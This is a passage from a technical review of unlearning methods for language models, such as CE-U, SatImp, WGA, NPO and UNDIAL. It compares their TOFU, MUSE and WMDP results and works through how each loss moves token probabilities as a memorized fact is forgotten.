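Yang also prints some answers from the 5% run after nine epochs. When asked which books Hina Ameen had written, the model invented two titles about marine biology, which is close to what a model that had never read about Ameen might do. But when asked which city Ameen was born in, it repeated "Honorable member" over and over.

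Yang attributes such failures to the base model's tendency to hallucinate rather than to the unlearning method. That may explain the marine biology books but not the repetition, since the same model answered the question fluently before CE-U. The repetition more likely occurs because the loss rules out the memorized token at each position without requiring the alternatives to make sense together. Once the model starts an answer with an unusual word, it is also producing text that CE-U never trained it on. The repetition is still surprising, because the loss has the same gradient as one that Welleck and colleagues designed to prevent it.

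### Is CE-U state of the art?

Yang claims state-of-the-art results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU without extra models or data. The paper's charts compare CE-U only with the four baselines from the original benchmark. CE-U beats them on the 1% task, where none of them reached an FQ of 0.05 even after ten epochs.

The claim does not hold against NPO, which Zhang and colleagues published almost a year before CE-U. The charts omit NPO, although Yang's review of related work credits it with strong results. On the 5% task, NPO with retain data scored an FQ of 0.79 and an MU of 0.57 in Fan and colleagues' runs. CE-U has a slightly higher MU, 0.61, but its FQ of 0.002 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. On the 10% task, none of CE-U's published epochs combines an FQ above 0.05 with a usable model.

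A fairer comparison would be with methods that also use only the forget set and the current model. Among these, CE-U is clearly better than plain GA, which reduced MU to zero on the 5% task, but this is a much narrower claim than the one in the paper.

The results also depend on tuning the learning rate for each task. The rate that worked best on the 5% task did almost nothing on the 1% task, where overlap on the forget set was still 0.85 after ten epochs. With the higher rate, the model forgot the two authors in the 1% task, but unlearning was much less selective on the 5% task, where overlap ended at 0.40 on the retain set and 0.35 on the forget set. With the smaller Phi-1.5 model, FQ never rose above 0.003 on the 1% task, and it passed 0.05 on the 10% task only when MU had reached zero.

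### Early stopping and added losses

Yang acknowledges that CE-U has no mechanism for preserving other knowledge and that performance declines as training continues, and recommends stopping early when using CE-U alone. Stopping early can preserve the model's utility, but the results on the 10% task suggest that it cannot also achieve successful unlearning. At the lower learning rate, MU was still 0.62 after four epochs, but FQ was only about 10⁻¹⁴. By the time FQ peaked at 0.00004, three epochs later, MU had dropped to 0.19.

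The other recommendations are to add a KL term that keeps the model near a reference model, or to train on retain examples at the same time, using General CE-U with r = 1. Either would make the method less simple, and Yang presents simplicity as CE-U's advantage. Training on retain examples as well amounts to unlikelihood on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set, which is close to what Welleck and colleagues did.

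Adding a retain loss should help, because the unlikelihood loss, like the NPO and WGA losses, cannot fall below zero. But the unlikelihood loss starts high on memorized text, at 4.6 for a token with a probability of 0.99. If every forget-set token starts there, the average retain loss could rise by up to 4.6/λ per token without raising the total loss, compared with 0.2/λ for WGA with a = 5. CE-U would need a much larger λ to put the same limit on that rise, and Yang reports no runs that test a retain loss in practice.

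## SatImp: weighting tokens of intermediate probability

CE-U acts most strongly on the tokens that a model predicts most confidently, many of which are ordinary grammar. SatImp returns to weighted gradient ascent (GA) and gives little weight to those tokens and to ones the model has already forgotten. Puning Yang and colleagues published it in May 2025 (a different Yang proposed CE-U). The name combines saturation and importance, two reasons for giving one token more weight than another.

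### Saturation and importance

Saturation refers to how far unlearning has gone. Weighting by saturation, as in WGA, gives a large weight to a token the model still remembers and reduces that weight as the model forgets the token.

A token's importance depends on what it contributes to the meaning. One TOFU question is which universities Hina Ameen attended to study geology, and the answer is the University of Karachi for her first degree and Cambridge for the later ones. "Karachi" and "Cambridge" give the facts, while the phrase "proceeded to obtain" in the same answer is ordinary English that the model needs for other text.

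To test importance, Yang and colleagues labelled the tokens in TOFU's answers by hand as important or unimportant. Four members of the team reviewed each example, and a label counted if at least half of them agreed, so an even split was enough. They gave important tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and all others 0.3. For saturation, they used the weight p/(p + 1), which is 0.5 for a fully memorized token and close to zero for a forgotten one.

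They tested importance and saturation weights on the 1% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B and no retain data. Importance weights gave an extraction strength (ES) of 0.41 on the retain set and 0.09 on the forget set, while saturation weights gave 0.39 and 0.06. Multiplying the two weights, with milder importance settings of 0.6 and 0.4, gave 0.43 and 0.06, which improved retention but only matched saturation alone on forgetting. The paper's discussion credits saturation with better retention and importance with better forgetting, the reverse of these results.

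The evidence for saturation is stronger in runs with retain data. On the 5% task, the best split of weights between hand-labelled important and unimportant tokens kept an ES of 0.41 on the retain set, while WGA with an exponent of 1 kept 0.66. Both methods removed essentially all the forgotten text. The hand-labelled weights don't shrink as the model forgets, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of tokens the model has already forgotten, and knowing which tokens carry the facts doesn't help much.

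Tests with these labels also show why a low ES doesn't prove that the facts are gone. On the 1% task with retain data, ES on the forget set fell from 0.86 to 0.14 when only the important tokens were pushed down, and to 0.12 when only the unimportant ones were. The model stopped reciting the answers in both cases. The labels did help retention, which scored 0.62 when the important tokens were targeted and 0.49 when the unimportant ones were.

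### Low probability as a substitute for labels

Labelling the important tokens in a real forget set by hand is impractical, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They ranked the tokens in each answer by the probability the model gave them and found that important tokens more often had low probabilities. This makes sense, because ordinary phrasing is easier to predict than a fact about one person.

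If important tokens tend to have low probability, then 1 − p can take the place of the label. This gives two simple weights:

SimSat: w = p^b

SimImp: w = (1 − p)^b

SimSat is the same as WGA. SimImp needs no labels, but p falls during unlearning while a label stays fixed, so SimImp does not distinguish tokens that are hard to guess from tokens the model has already forgotten. Its gradient on the target token's logit has magnitude (1 − p)^(b+1), which grows as the model forgets, so it has the same fault as plain GA.

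The evidence for the substitute may also be partly circular, because Yang and colleagues recorded the ranks throughout training, not only in the original model. If those runs used the importance weights, as their description suggests, the training itself was lowering the probabilities of the labelled tokens.

Thoroughly memorized facts are another difficult case. If a phone number appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model may predict each digit with a probability of 0.9999. Measured by 1 − p, those digits are no more important than a predictable word like "the", even though a privacy request would target them.

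Later papers have looked for better signals of a token's importance. In a TOFU example, *Learning What to Forget* shows that SatImp gives substantial weight to structural words as well as to the facts. The paper proposes instead to judge a token's importance by whether the model can unlearn it without getting worse on the retain set. Its method learns the weights during unlearning, using a simple scoring function on the model's internal representations.

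Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, argue that the probability of the correct token doesn't capture the model's overall state. They instead use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, and find that informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones. The two measures can differ. Suppose a partly unlearned model gives Lahore 95% and Karachi 4%. For Karachi, 1 − p is 0.96, which suggests an important token, but the entropy is low because nearly all the probability is on Lahore.

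### How sharp the weights should be

The exponent b controls how much the weights vary between tokens. When b is near zero, both methods reduce to GA. These are the ES scores for Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task with retain data.

| Exponent b | SimSat, retain | SimSat, forget | SimImp, retain | SimImp, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.277 | 0.0002 | 0.172 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.0000 | 0.270 | 0.000 |
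| 0.5 | 0.593 | 0.0002 | 0.329 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.0002 | 0.314 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.0010 | 0.355 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.0131 | 0.386 | 0.000 |

Raising b to 1 gives most of SimSat's benefit. Higher values hardly improve retention and leave slightly more of the text meant to be forgotten. Yang and colleagues say that a larger exponent also helps retention under SimImp, but SimImp's retention stays far below SimSat's at every setting. With the smaller Phi-1.5 model, SimImp's retention score never exceeded 0.14 on this task.

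### Selecting tokens outright

A simpler alternative to weighting tokens is to apply the loss to only some of them. Yang and colleagues tried selecting the least probable tokens, the most probable ones or a random sample. On the 5% task, the best result with complete forgetting came from selecting the most probable 80% of tokens, which kept an ES of 0.56 on the retain set. This was clearly better than GA but worse than SimSat's 0.66.

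Selection was also fragile. ES on the forget set jumped from zero to 0.41 when the loss used only the most probable 70% of tokens, and to 0.69 with 60%. This is probably because GA's gradient on a token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which is close to zero for the most probable tokens in a memorized answer, so a loss restricted to them barely changes the model.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a sharp cut-off, because selection also changes the overall size of the gradient, as *Unlearning What Matters* acknowledges about its own method. This change alters the balance between forgetting and retention.

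Yang and colleagues also found that when they trained on the most probable tokens, training went through three stages, separated by sharp changes in the gradient. The model quickly forgot the target text, then recovered some of what it should have kept, and finally collapsed. They recommend stopping in the middle stage. This may be useful to developers, who could recognize that stage from the training curves without a retrained model for comparison.

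### One weight per token, group, answer or batch

The earlier finding that finer units work better comes from runs that used SimSat's weight. Llama-2-7B scored as follows on the 5% task with b = 0.7:

| Unit that shares a weight | ES, retain | ES, forget |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.636 | 0.000 |
| Group of tokens with similar weights | 0.529 | 0.000 |
| Whole answer | 0.553 | 0.148 |
| Training batch | 0.442 | 0.135 |

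Like NPO, weighting whole answers left some of the memorized text in place. On the 10% task, it preserved more of the retain set than weighting individual tokens did (0.73 against 0.66), but left an ES of 0.18 on the forget set.

Something besides the unit may have differed between these runs. At b = 0.01, the weights are nearly uniform at the start, so the four versions should behave much alike, but the token and group versions kept 0.28 of ES on the retain set and the other two only 0.09. Perhaps the code averages the losses differently for longer units. The case for weighting single tokens is still sound in principle, but these runs probably exaggerate the advantage.

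### What does NPO's weight do?

Wang and colleagues had concluded that NPO gives more weight to the answers it can unlearn safely. At several points in an NPO run, they estimated how a GA step on each forget-set answer alone would affect performance on the retain set. Answers with large NPO weights tended to have effects near zero, though there were exceptions, and with β = 1 some answers with middling weights had very harmful effects.

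Yang and colleagues plotted NPO's weights against the loss and found that the larger weights went to answers to which the model still assigned high probability. They classify NPO as a saturation method and say that this contradicts the earlier view that it concentrates on key tokens.

Wang and colleagues had made a slightly different claim, about whole answers. When they applied NPO's formula to single tokens, it did not always give larger weights to the informative ones. For example, in an answer about an invented literary prize, parts of the prize's name got small weights and "his" got a fairly large one.

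The two findings are compatible. If the model still predicts an answer with near certainty, GA's gradient on it is small, so a step on that answer barely affects the forget or retain set. NPO gives the same answer a weight near 1 because its probability has hardly changed. The apparent preference for harmless answers may therefore be a side effect of saturation. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the favoured answers contributed less to unlearning, as expected under this explanation.

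### The final weight

SatImp multiplies the two simple weights:

L_SatImp = Σ_t w_t log p_t,  where w_t = p_t^b₁ (1 − p_t)^b₂

For TOFU, Yang and colleagues set b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 1. The weight then peaks at p = b₁/(b₁ + b₂) = 5/6, or about 0.83.

| Probability of target token | p⁵ | 1 − p | SatImp weight | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 14% |
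| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 58% |
| 0.83 | 0.394 | 0.17 | 0.067 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 | 0.01% |

"Intermediate" here means fairly high, since the weight is above half its peak only for probabilities between about 0.61 and 0.96. Multiplying by p⁵ also fixes SimImp's main fault, because the weight shrinks once the model has forgotten a token.

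SatImp starts slowly on thoroughly memorized text. GA's push on the logit already contains a factor of 1 − p, and SatImp's weight adds another, so its push is p⁵(1 − p)². At a probability of 0.99, this is about 0.0001, a hundredth of GA's. The probability of such a token may not fall much until training on less certain tokens lowers it.

Like WGA, SatImp needs a stop-gradient on the weight. Without one, training would pull each token's probability towards about 0.69 instead of zero. Using p⁵/5 − p⁶/6 as the loss for each token gives the intended gradient without a stop-gradient.

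This form also shows that the forget loss starts at no more than 1/30 per token, compared with 1 for WGA with an exponent of 1. With the same retain weight λ, lowering SatImp's forget loss can therefore offset much less damage to the retain set. Yang and colleagues list a λ of 1 for WGA but give no value for SatImp, so some of SatImp's better retention may come from a weaker forget loss.

### Results on TOFU

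These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, with the ordinary next-token loss on retain data. FQ is forget quality and MU is model utility.

| Method | ES, retain | ES, forget | FQ | MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.853 | 0.848 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.635 |
| GA | 0.206 | 0.000 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.532 |
| NPO | 0.579 | 0.109 | 0.05 | 0.617 |
| WGA | 0.665 | 0.0002 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.620 |
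| SatImp | 0.688 | 0.003 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.621 |

SatImp preserves slightly more of the retain set than WGA but also slightly more of the forget set, though both methods remove nearly all of the forget set. In six comparisons across the two models and three task sizes, SatImp had the higher retain score every time, and WGA forgot more in five. The differences are small, and the paper does not report how much the scores vary across repeated runs.

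The comparison with WGA also depends on WGA's exponent. The paper says that WGA used an exponent of 2, but the WGA scores it reports for Llama-2-7B match its own results for an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, WGA beats SatImp on both ES scores on the 10% task, with a higher retain score (0.673 against 0.667) and a lower forget score (0.002 against 0.015). On the 5% task, SatImp's retain score is higher than WGA's at every WGA exponent tested.

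A comparison with WGA at an exponent of 5 is more informative, since SatImp is the same loss with an extra factor of 1 − p. The extra factor lowered ES on the forget set in all six settings, often by about half. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, ES fell from 0.013 to 0.003 while retention rose from 0.672 to 0.688, but retention fell slightly in four of the six settings. The importance factor therefore seems to help mainly by improving forgetting at a high exponent.

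SatImp still depends on retain data. Trained without it, the model had an ES of 0.65 on the retain set after the 1% task, well above WGA's 0.48. On the 5% task, its retain ES was 0.008 and its MU was zero, while NPO had an MU of 0.39. Yang and colleagues describe this collapse as a common disadvantage of weighting single tokens.

### A forget quality lower than before unlearning

SatImp's FQ of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ is lower than the untouched model's, so by this measure SatImp moved the model further from the ideal for influence removal. The gap between truth-ratio distributions that determines FQ rose from 0.40 before unlearning to about 0.44 after SatImp, compared with 0.29 after WGA and 0.14 after NPO.

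Yang and colleagues discount FQ because it measures only the difference from the retrained model, and they interpret a very low ES together with a low FQ as a sign that unlearning removed more than retraining did. This may well have happened, and it counts as success if the goal is full removal but as over-unlearning if the goal is influence removal.

SatImp and WGA also overshot on MUSE's news articles. With retain data, SatImp had a privacy-leakage score of 50.5 and WGA 97.5, both far above the ideal of zero. Their utility was about the same, at 36.1 and 35.5. SatImp did better here, but Yang and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint mainly by its leakage score, and a developer without a retrained model could not choose checkpoints that way.

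### Results on WMDP

Yang and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model for 125 steps to unlearn hazardous knowledge, where full removal is the natural goal. The table gives accuracy, and random guessing would score about 0.25. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, scrambles the model's internal representations of the hazardous text.

| Method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | Biology, with retain data | Cyber, with retain data | MMLU, with retain data |
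|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.646 | 0.392 | 0.585 | 0.646 | 0.392 | 0.585 |
| GA | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.427 |
| NPO | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.561 | 0.265 | 0.307 | 0.443 |
| WGA | 0.247 | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.299 | 0.481 |
| RMU | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.319 | 0.349 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| SatImp | 0.247 | 0.246 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 0.282 | 0.539 |

Without retain data, SatImp reduces biology accuracy to chance, but accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, also falls from 0.585 to 0.320. The model loses about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, which would make it useless in practice. WGA does slightly worse. A model trained with NPO keeps nearly all of its general knowledge, but also most of its biology knowledge.

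Yang and colleagues call this an example of ineffective unlearning by NPO and use it as further evidence against FQ, on which NPO had done well. Their runs with retain data weaken the argument, because there NPO lowers biology accuracy to 0.265. Strangely, NPO forgot more with a retain term than without one, and cybersecurity accuracy rose in the run without it, so that run may not be a fair test of NPO.

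With retain data, SatImp looks much better. It holds biology accuracy near guessing and keeps 86% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, compared with 69% for WGA. Its lead is larger than on TOFU, and the settings were carried over from TOFU without adjustment. However, the paper describes the retain set as coming from MMLU, which is also the test of retention. If training used the test questions, the scores with retain data would be too high for every method.

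### Why NPO's score more than tripled

On the 5% TOFU task, NPO had an ES of 0.175 on the retain set in the WGA paper and 0.579 in the SatImp paper. Both papers used Llama-2-7B, five epochs, a batch size of 16 and the same peak learning rate, but some other settings differed.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retain loss | KL divergence from the original model | Ordinary next-token loss |
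| Weight on NPO's retain loss | 1 | Searched from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| NPO's β | 0.5 | Searched from 0.05 to 0.2 |
| ES on retain set before unlearning | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| After GA | 0.030 | 0.206 |
| After NPO | 0.175 | 0.579 |
| After WGA | 0.471 | 0.665 |

The smaller β, which brings NPO closer to GA, and the smaller retain weight should both have made NPO's retention worse. The starting models differ by only 0.025. The type of retain loss is therefore the most likely cause of the improvement among the listed settings. GA and WGA also improved, which is consistent with a shared cause. In the SatImp paper, NPO without any retain data scored 0.107, so the KL term in the earlier paper may have had very little effect.

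The test questions may also have differed. Wang and colleagues held out 400 retain questions from unlearning. Yang and colleagues don't mention a split like this, and if they computed the retain loss on the same questions they later used for testing, every method would score higher.

WGA's lead over NPO shrank from 0.30 to 0.09 between the two papers. NPO's score changed by 0.40, about 17 times SatImp's margin over WGA on the same task.

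## The four losses compared on one token

Changes to the retain loss and other settings can more than triple a method's score, so benchmark tables are a poor guide to what each forget loss does. On a single token, with no retain term, optimizer or other text, each loss is a rule for how far to move the target token's logit, and we can compare these rules exactly.

### Gradient ascent with a weight

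A gradient ascent (GA) step of size η lowers the target token's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other token's logit by ηp_i. A token weight w multiplies both changes:

Δz_y = −η w (1 − p_y)

Δz_i = +η w p_i  for every other token i

Yang and colleagues write GA, WGA, NPO and SatImp as weights of this kind. CE-U trains towards a target distribution, but the logit gradients Yang derives for it fit the same formula, with the odds of the target token as the weight.

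| Loss | Token weight w |
|---|---|
| GA | 1 |
| WGA | p_y^a |
| SatImp | p_y^b₁ (1 − p_y)^b₂ |
| CE-U | p_y/(1 − p_y) |

These weights hold if the code applies the stop-gradients. The weights for WGA and SatImp never exceed 1. CE-U's weight grows without limit as p_y approaches 1, but the size of its gradient with respect to the logit stays below 1.

General CE-U, whose target gives the token probability r, also belongs to this family, with weight (p_y − r)/(1 − p_y).

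### UNDIAL's first step

UNDIAL trains the model towards a frozen copy of its original predictions in which the target token's logit is lower by g. Let s = 1 − e^−g, which is 0.95 when g = 3. At the first step the model still matches the original, so the target distribution can be written in terms of the model's current probabilities:

q_y = (1 − s) p_y / (1 − s p_y)

q_i = p_i / (1 − s p_y)  for every other token i

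Subtracting these from p_y and p_i gives the GA gradient multiplied by

w = s p_y / (1 − s p_y)

As g grows, s approaches 1 and this becomes CE-U's weight. Since 1 − s p_y equals (1 − p_y) + p_y e^−g, the two losses agree only if e^−g is much smaller than 1 − p_y. For a token with probability 0.90, g = 10 is large enough, and both losses lower the logit by 0.90. For a token with probability 0.9999, UNDIAL with g = 10 lowers it by 0.69 and CE-U by 1.00.

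From the second step on, no token weight can make gradient ascent reproduce UNDIAL's update. Weighted gradient ascent always moves the target token's logit in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction. UNDIAL compares each token's probability with its own frozen target probability, so it can lower the logits of the target token and an alternative in the same step if both probabilities are above their frozen values.

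### One step on four cities

This comparison reuses the sentence about Hina Ameen's birthplace, now with starting probabilities of 0.90 for Karachi, 0.06 for Lahore, 0.03 for Cairo and 0.01 for Oslo. The table shows how one step of size 1 changes each logit. NPO treats "Karachi" as a complete one-token answer.

| Loss | w | Karachi | Lahore | Cairo | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
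| NPO, β = 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| WGA, a = 5 | 0.59 | −0.059 | +0.035 | +0.018 | +0.006 |
| SatImp, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1 | 0.059 | −0.0059 | +0.0035 | +0.0018 | +0.0006 |
| UNDIAL, g = 3 | 5.9 | −0.59 | +0.35 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| CE-U | 9 | −0.90 | +0.54 | +0.27 | +0.09 |

Every row is a multiple of the GA row, so the losses all start in the same direction. CE-U's first step is about 150 times as large as SatImp's.

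Much of that difference disappears in practice, since a developer can raise the learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer that both Yang and Dorna and colleagues used, also divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying an entire loss by 150 changes little. The size of the push does matter when there is a retain loss, because it affects the balance between forgetting and retaining. How the push varies from token to token and how it changes as the model forgets also matter, since adjusting the learning rate can't correct for either.

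### The push as the token is forgotten

The next table gives the downward push on Karachi's logit at three points during unlearning. The starting probability is 0.90 in every case, which fixes NPO's reference probability and UNDIAL's target.

| Loss | p_y = 0.90 | p_y = 0.50 | p_y = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| WGA, a = 5 | 0.059 | 0.016 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
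| SatImp, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1 | 0.006 | 0.008 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CE-U | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL, g = 3 | 0.59 | 0.19 | −0.30 |

GA pushes ten times harder on Karachi once the token is forgotten than when it is memorized. NPO follows GA closely until Karachi has lost almost half its probability, then weakens. At a probability of 0.01, NPO still pushes about twice as hard as it did at the start, while WGA and SatImp exert almost no push. CE-U also weakens, but only in proportion to the probability.

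SatImp's weight is larger at a probability of 0.90 than at 0.50, but its push is slightly stronger at 0.50 because the push peaks at 0.71, a lower probability than where the weight peaks.

UNDIAL is the only loss in the table that ever raises Karachi's logit. Its target probability for Karachi is 0.31, so its downward push on the logit is p_y − 0.31, which is negative when p_y is below 0.31. The other five losses have weights that never go below zero, so they can stop lowering the logit but can't raise it, even if training on other text has driven it far too low. General CE-U, which isn't in the table, would also raise the logit, since its weight is negative whenever p_y is below r.

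UNDIAL's correction is only as good as its target, and a target of 0.31 leaves Karachi a likely answer. Raising g to 10 lowers the target to 0.0004, but then UNDIAL's pushes on Karachi are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01, the same as CE-U's to two decimal places. At that setting, UNDIAL rarely pulls the token back up.

### Strongly memorized tokens

A real answer contains tokens of varying certainty, and the losses divide their effort among them differently. Suppose that one token in the answer starts at 0.99 and another at 0.60. These are the pushes at the first step:

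| Loss | Token at 0.99 | Token at 0.60 | Ratio, 0.60 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 |
| WGA, a = 5 | 0.0095 | 0.031 | 3.3 |
| SatImp, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 131 |
| UNDIAL, g = 3 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| CE-U | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Only CE-U updates the more certain token more strongly. SatImp barely updates it, even compared with GA. WGA and UNDIAL split their updates between the two tokens in almost the same ratio here, although WGA reweights tokens and UNDIAL changes the targets.

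The similarity depends on the settings. UNDIAL's initial push is strongest for a token whose probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g/2)), which is 0.82 for g = 3 and 0.993 for g = 10. WGA's is strongest at a/(a + 1), which is 0.83 for a = 5. A developer who wants to remove a memorized phone number would therefore get a much stronger initial push from CE-U, or from UNDIAL with a large g, than from SatImp. However, CE-U and UNDIAL with a large g push just as hard on predictable grammar.

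### How many steps forgetting takes

Because the push changes as the probability falls, the losses can need very different numbers of steps to lower the probability by the same amount. The table gives the approximate number of steps of size 0.1 for Karachi, again starting from a probability of 0.90 and updating the four logits directly.

| Loss | 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
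| GA | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| NPO, β = 0.5 | 70 | 25 | 45 |
| WGA, a = 5 | 330 | 150,000 | over 10 billion |
| SatImp, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1 | 1,300 | 170,000 | over 10 billion |
| CE-U | 20 | 60 | 490 |
| UNDIAL, g = 3 | 40 | never | never |

GA speeds up during training, while CE-U starts fastest and then slows down. WGA and SatImp with an exponent of 5 would leave Karachi's probability a little below 0.50 for any realistic length of training.

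That seems to conflict with the TOFU results, where both methods stop the model from reciting almost all of the forget set. Wang and colleagues describe a run on the 5% task as only about 60 steps. Part of the explanation is that extraction strength (ES) falls as soon as another token becomes more likely than the memorized one, and in this example Lahore overtakes Karachi while Karachi still has a probability of about 0.43. The optimizer also enlarges small gradients, but much of the forgetting probably comes from training on other tokens.

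### Why a fading push doesn't protect other knowledge

At any given set of probabilities, the weighted losses (GA, NPO, WGA, SatImp and CE-U) all move this token's logits in the same direction and differ only in how far they move them. If the steps are small, they take the four cities through the same sequence of probabilities at different speeds. When Karachi's probability reaches 0.10, its logit has fallen by 2.75 and Lahore's has risen by 2.02 with any of these losses.

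The last layer of a language model shows what this means for other text. It computes the logits by multiplying an internal vector h, which represents the text so far, by a matrix of weights that every prediction shares. Suppose training changes only this matrix. If unlearning changes the logits after one passage by Δz, it also changes the logits after another passage, with vector h′, by

Δz′ = κ Δz,  where κ = (h · h′)/(h · h)

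The factor κ measures how much the two internal vectors overlap. For example, the model should still complete "The largest city in Pakistan is" correctly. If it initially gives Karachi 0.70 and Lahore 0.30 here, and κ is 0.3, then by the time Karachi has fallen to 0.10 in the sentence about Ameen, its probability in this sentence has dropped to 0.36, and the model wrongly answers Lahore.

Another 100 steps of GA would reduce the correct answer's probability to below 0.002, while 100 steps of WGA with a = 5 would leave it at 0.36. A fading weight prevents this later drop but not the earlier one, because the weight depends only on the probability of the token to be forgotten and would be the same if the model had learned nothing about Pakistan.

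UNDIAL has the same limitation. With g = 3, Karachi's probability settles at 0.31 in the sentence about Ameen and at 0.49 in the other sentence. Stopping a weighted loss when Karachi reached 0.31 in the first sentence would leave it at 0.47 in the second. If a probability falls too far, UNDIAL corrects it only in the text it trains on, so it can't correct a model that has started giving Lahore as the largest city.

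These figures are only an illustration, because real training changes every layer and acts on thousands of tokens at once, but measurements on real models are consistent with the same explanation. In Wang and colleagues' G-effect measurements of GA, the most harmful steps were between 20 and 40, after which the G-effect returned to near zero. They warn that this doesn't mean the model has recovered, because the damage accumulates. They also found that when they limited the extent of unlearning, even plain GA could do more to remove the unwanted text than to damage the rest.

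Yang's results for CE-U on the 10% TOFU task are a more direct test, since CE-U's gradient on the target token's logit equals that token's probability. The table shows the average length-adjusted probability of the correct answers for Llama-2-7B at the higher learning rate.

| After epoch | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

By the start of the third epoch, the typical push on the forget set was small, but the probability of the retained answers still fell more than tenfold during that epoch. The average may hide a few forget-set tokens that were still likely, and CE-U pushes hardest on those. The weaker typical push did not protect the retained authors, whose answers share their style and format with the ones being forgotten.

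A retain loss can counteract such damage because it measures performance on text the model should still predict well. In the example, it would raise Karachi's probability in the sentence about Pakistan's largest city if the retain set contained that sentence or a similar one.

### Memory, data and tuning

The losses also differ in what a developer needs to run them.

| Loss | Needed from the original model | Retain data | Settings in the forget loss | When to stop |
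|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | Nothing | Yes | None | Critical |
| NPO | One probability per answer | Yes, in practice | β | Important |
| WGA | Nothing | Yes | a | Less critical if a is large |
| SatImp | Nothing | Yes | b₁, b₂ | Less critical if b₁ is large |
| CE-U | Nothing | Optional, but advisable | None | Critical without retain data |
| UNDIAL | A full set of logits per token | Optional | g | Built into the target |

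A frozen copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. NPO can avoid keeping this copy in memory because it needs only one number from it for each answer, and the developer can compute those numbers in advance. The 5% TOFU task has 200 answers, so it requires 200 numbers.

UNDIAL needs the original model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 64 kilobytes per token of text. Storing the logits would take about 51 gigabytes for the 0.8 million tokens in MUSE's news forget set, and more than 200 gigabytes for the enlarged set of 3.3 million tokens. Keeping the frozen model and running it again on each batch usually takes fewer resources, and adds roughly a third to the compute for a training step.

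LoRA removes most of the memory overhead. Since the original weights stay frozen, switching off the weights LoRA adds recovers the original model. Dong and colleagues used LoRA to fit their MUSE training onto a single Nvidia A100 GPU.

WGA, SatImp and CE-U need no reference model for the forget loss. Adding a KL retain term requires one, because the term uses the original model's predictions on the retain set. Using the ordinary next-token loss as the retain term requires only the retain text.

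The code library for Dorna and colleagues' benchmark, locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024), includes all four losses. Dorna and colleagues write UNDIAL's loss as a KL divergence from the adjusted original logits. With a frozen target, this has the same gradient as the cross-entropy in Dong and colleagues' paper. But Dorna and colleagues also add a retain loss, which the original method was meant to do without, so their version needs retain data and has another setting to tune.

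Their search gives an idea of how much work tuning takes. For UNDIAL, they tried 27 combinations of three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of g (3, 10 and 30). They also tried 27 for NPO, with β in place of g. The highest learning rate they tried for UNDIAL was 0.0003, six times the highest for NPO, so a developer who switches between the two can't assume the same range will work.

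They report that experiments on a one-billion-parameter model take about 15 minutes each and use 20 gigabytes of GPU memory, so 27 runs take about seven hours. A similar search would take 9 runs for CE-U, which has no setting of its own, and 81 for SatImp, which has two.

SatImp's exponents are also hard to tune separately from the retain weight. Yang and colleagues note that smaller exponents produce larger weights. The maximum weight is 0.067 with b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 1, but 0.25 with both exponents at 1. Lowering b₁ to change which tokens are weighted most therefore also strengthens the forget loss relative to the retain loss, and a developer who doesn't adjust λ may attribute the result to the wrong cause.

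Deciding when to stop is harder still, because the developer has to know how much forgetting is enough. Dorna and colleagues chose among their runs by memorization and utility alone. They considered tuning on privacy impractical, since it would have required a model trained without the forget set and comparable text that the model had never seen. UNDIAL's training can run until it settles, but the developer still has to choose in advance where it will settle by setting g. Without a retrained model, the developer can't directly tell whether Karachi should end at 0.31 or at 0.0004.

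## What replaces the forgotten text

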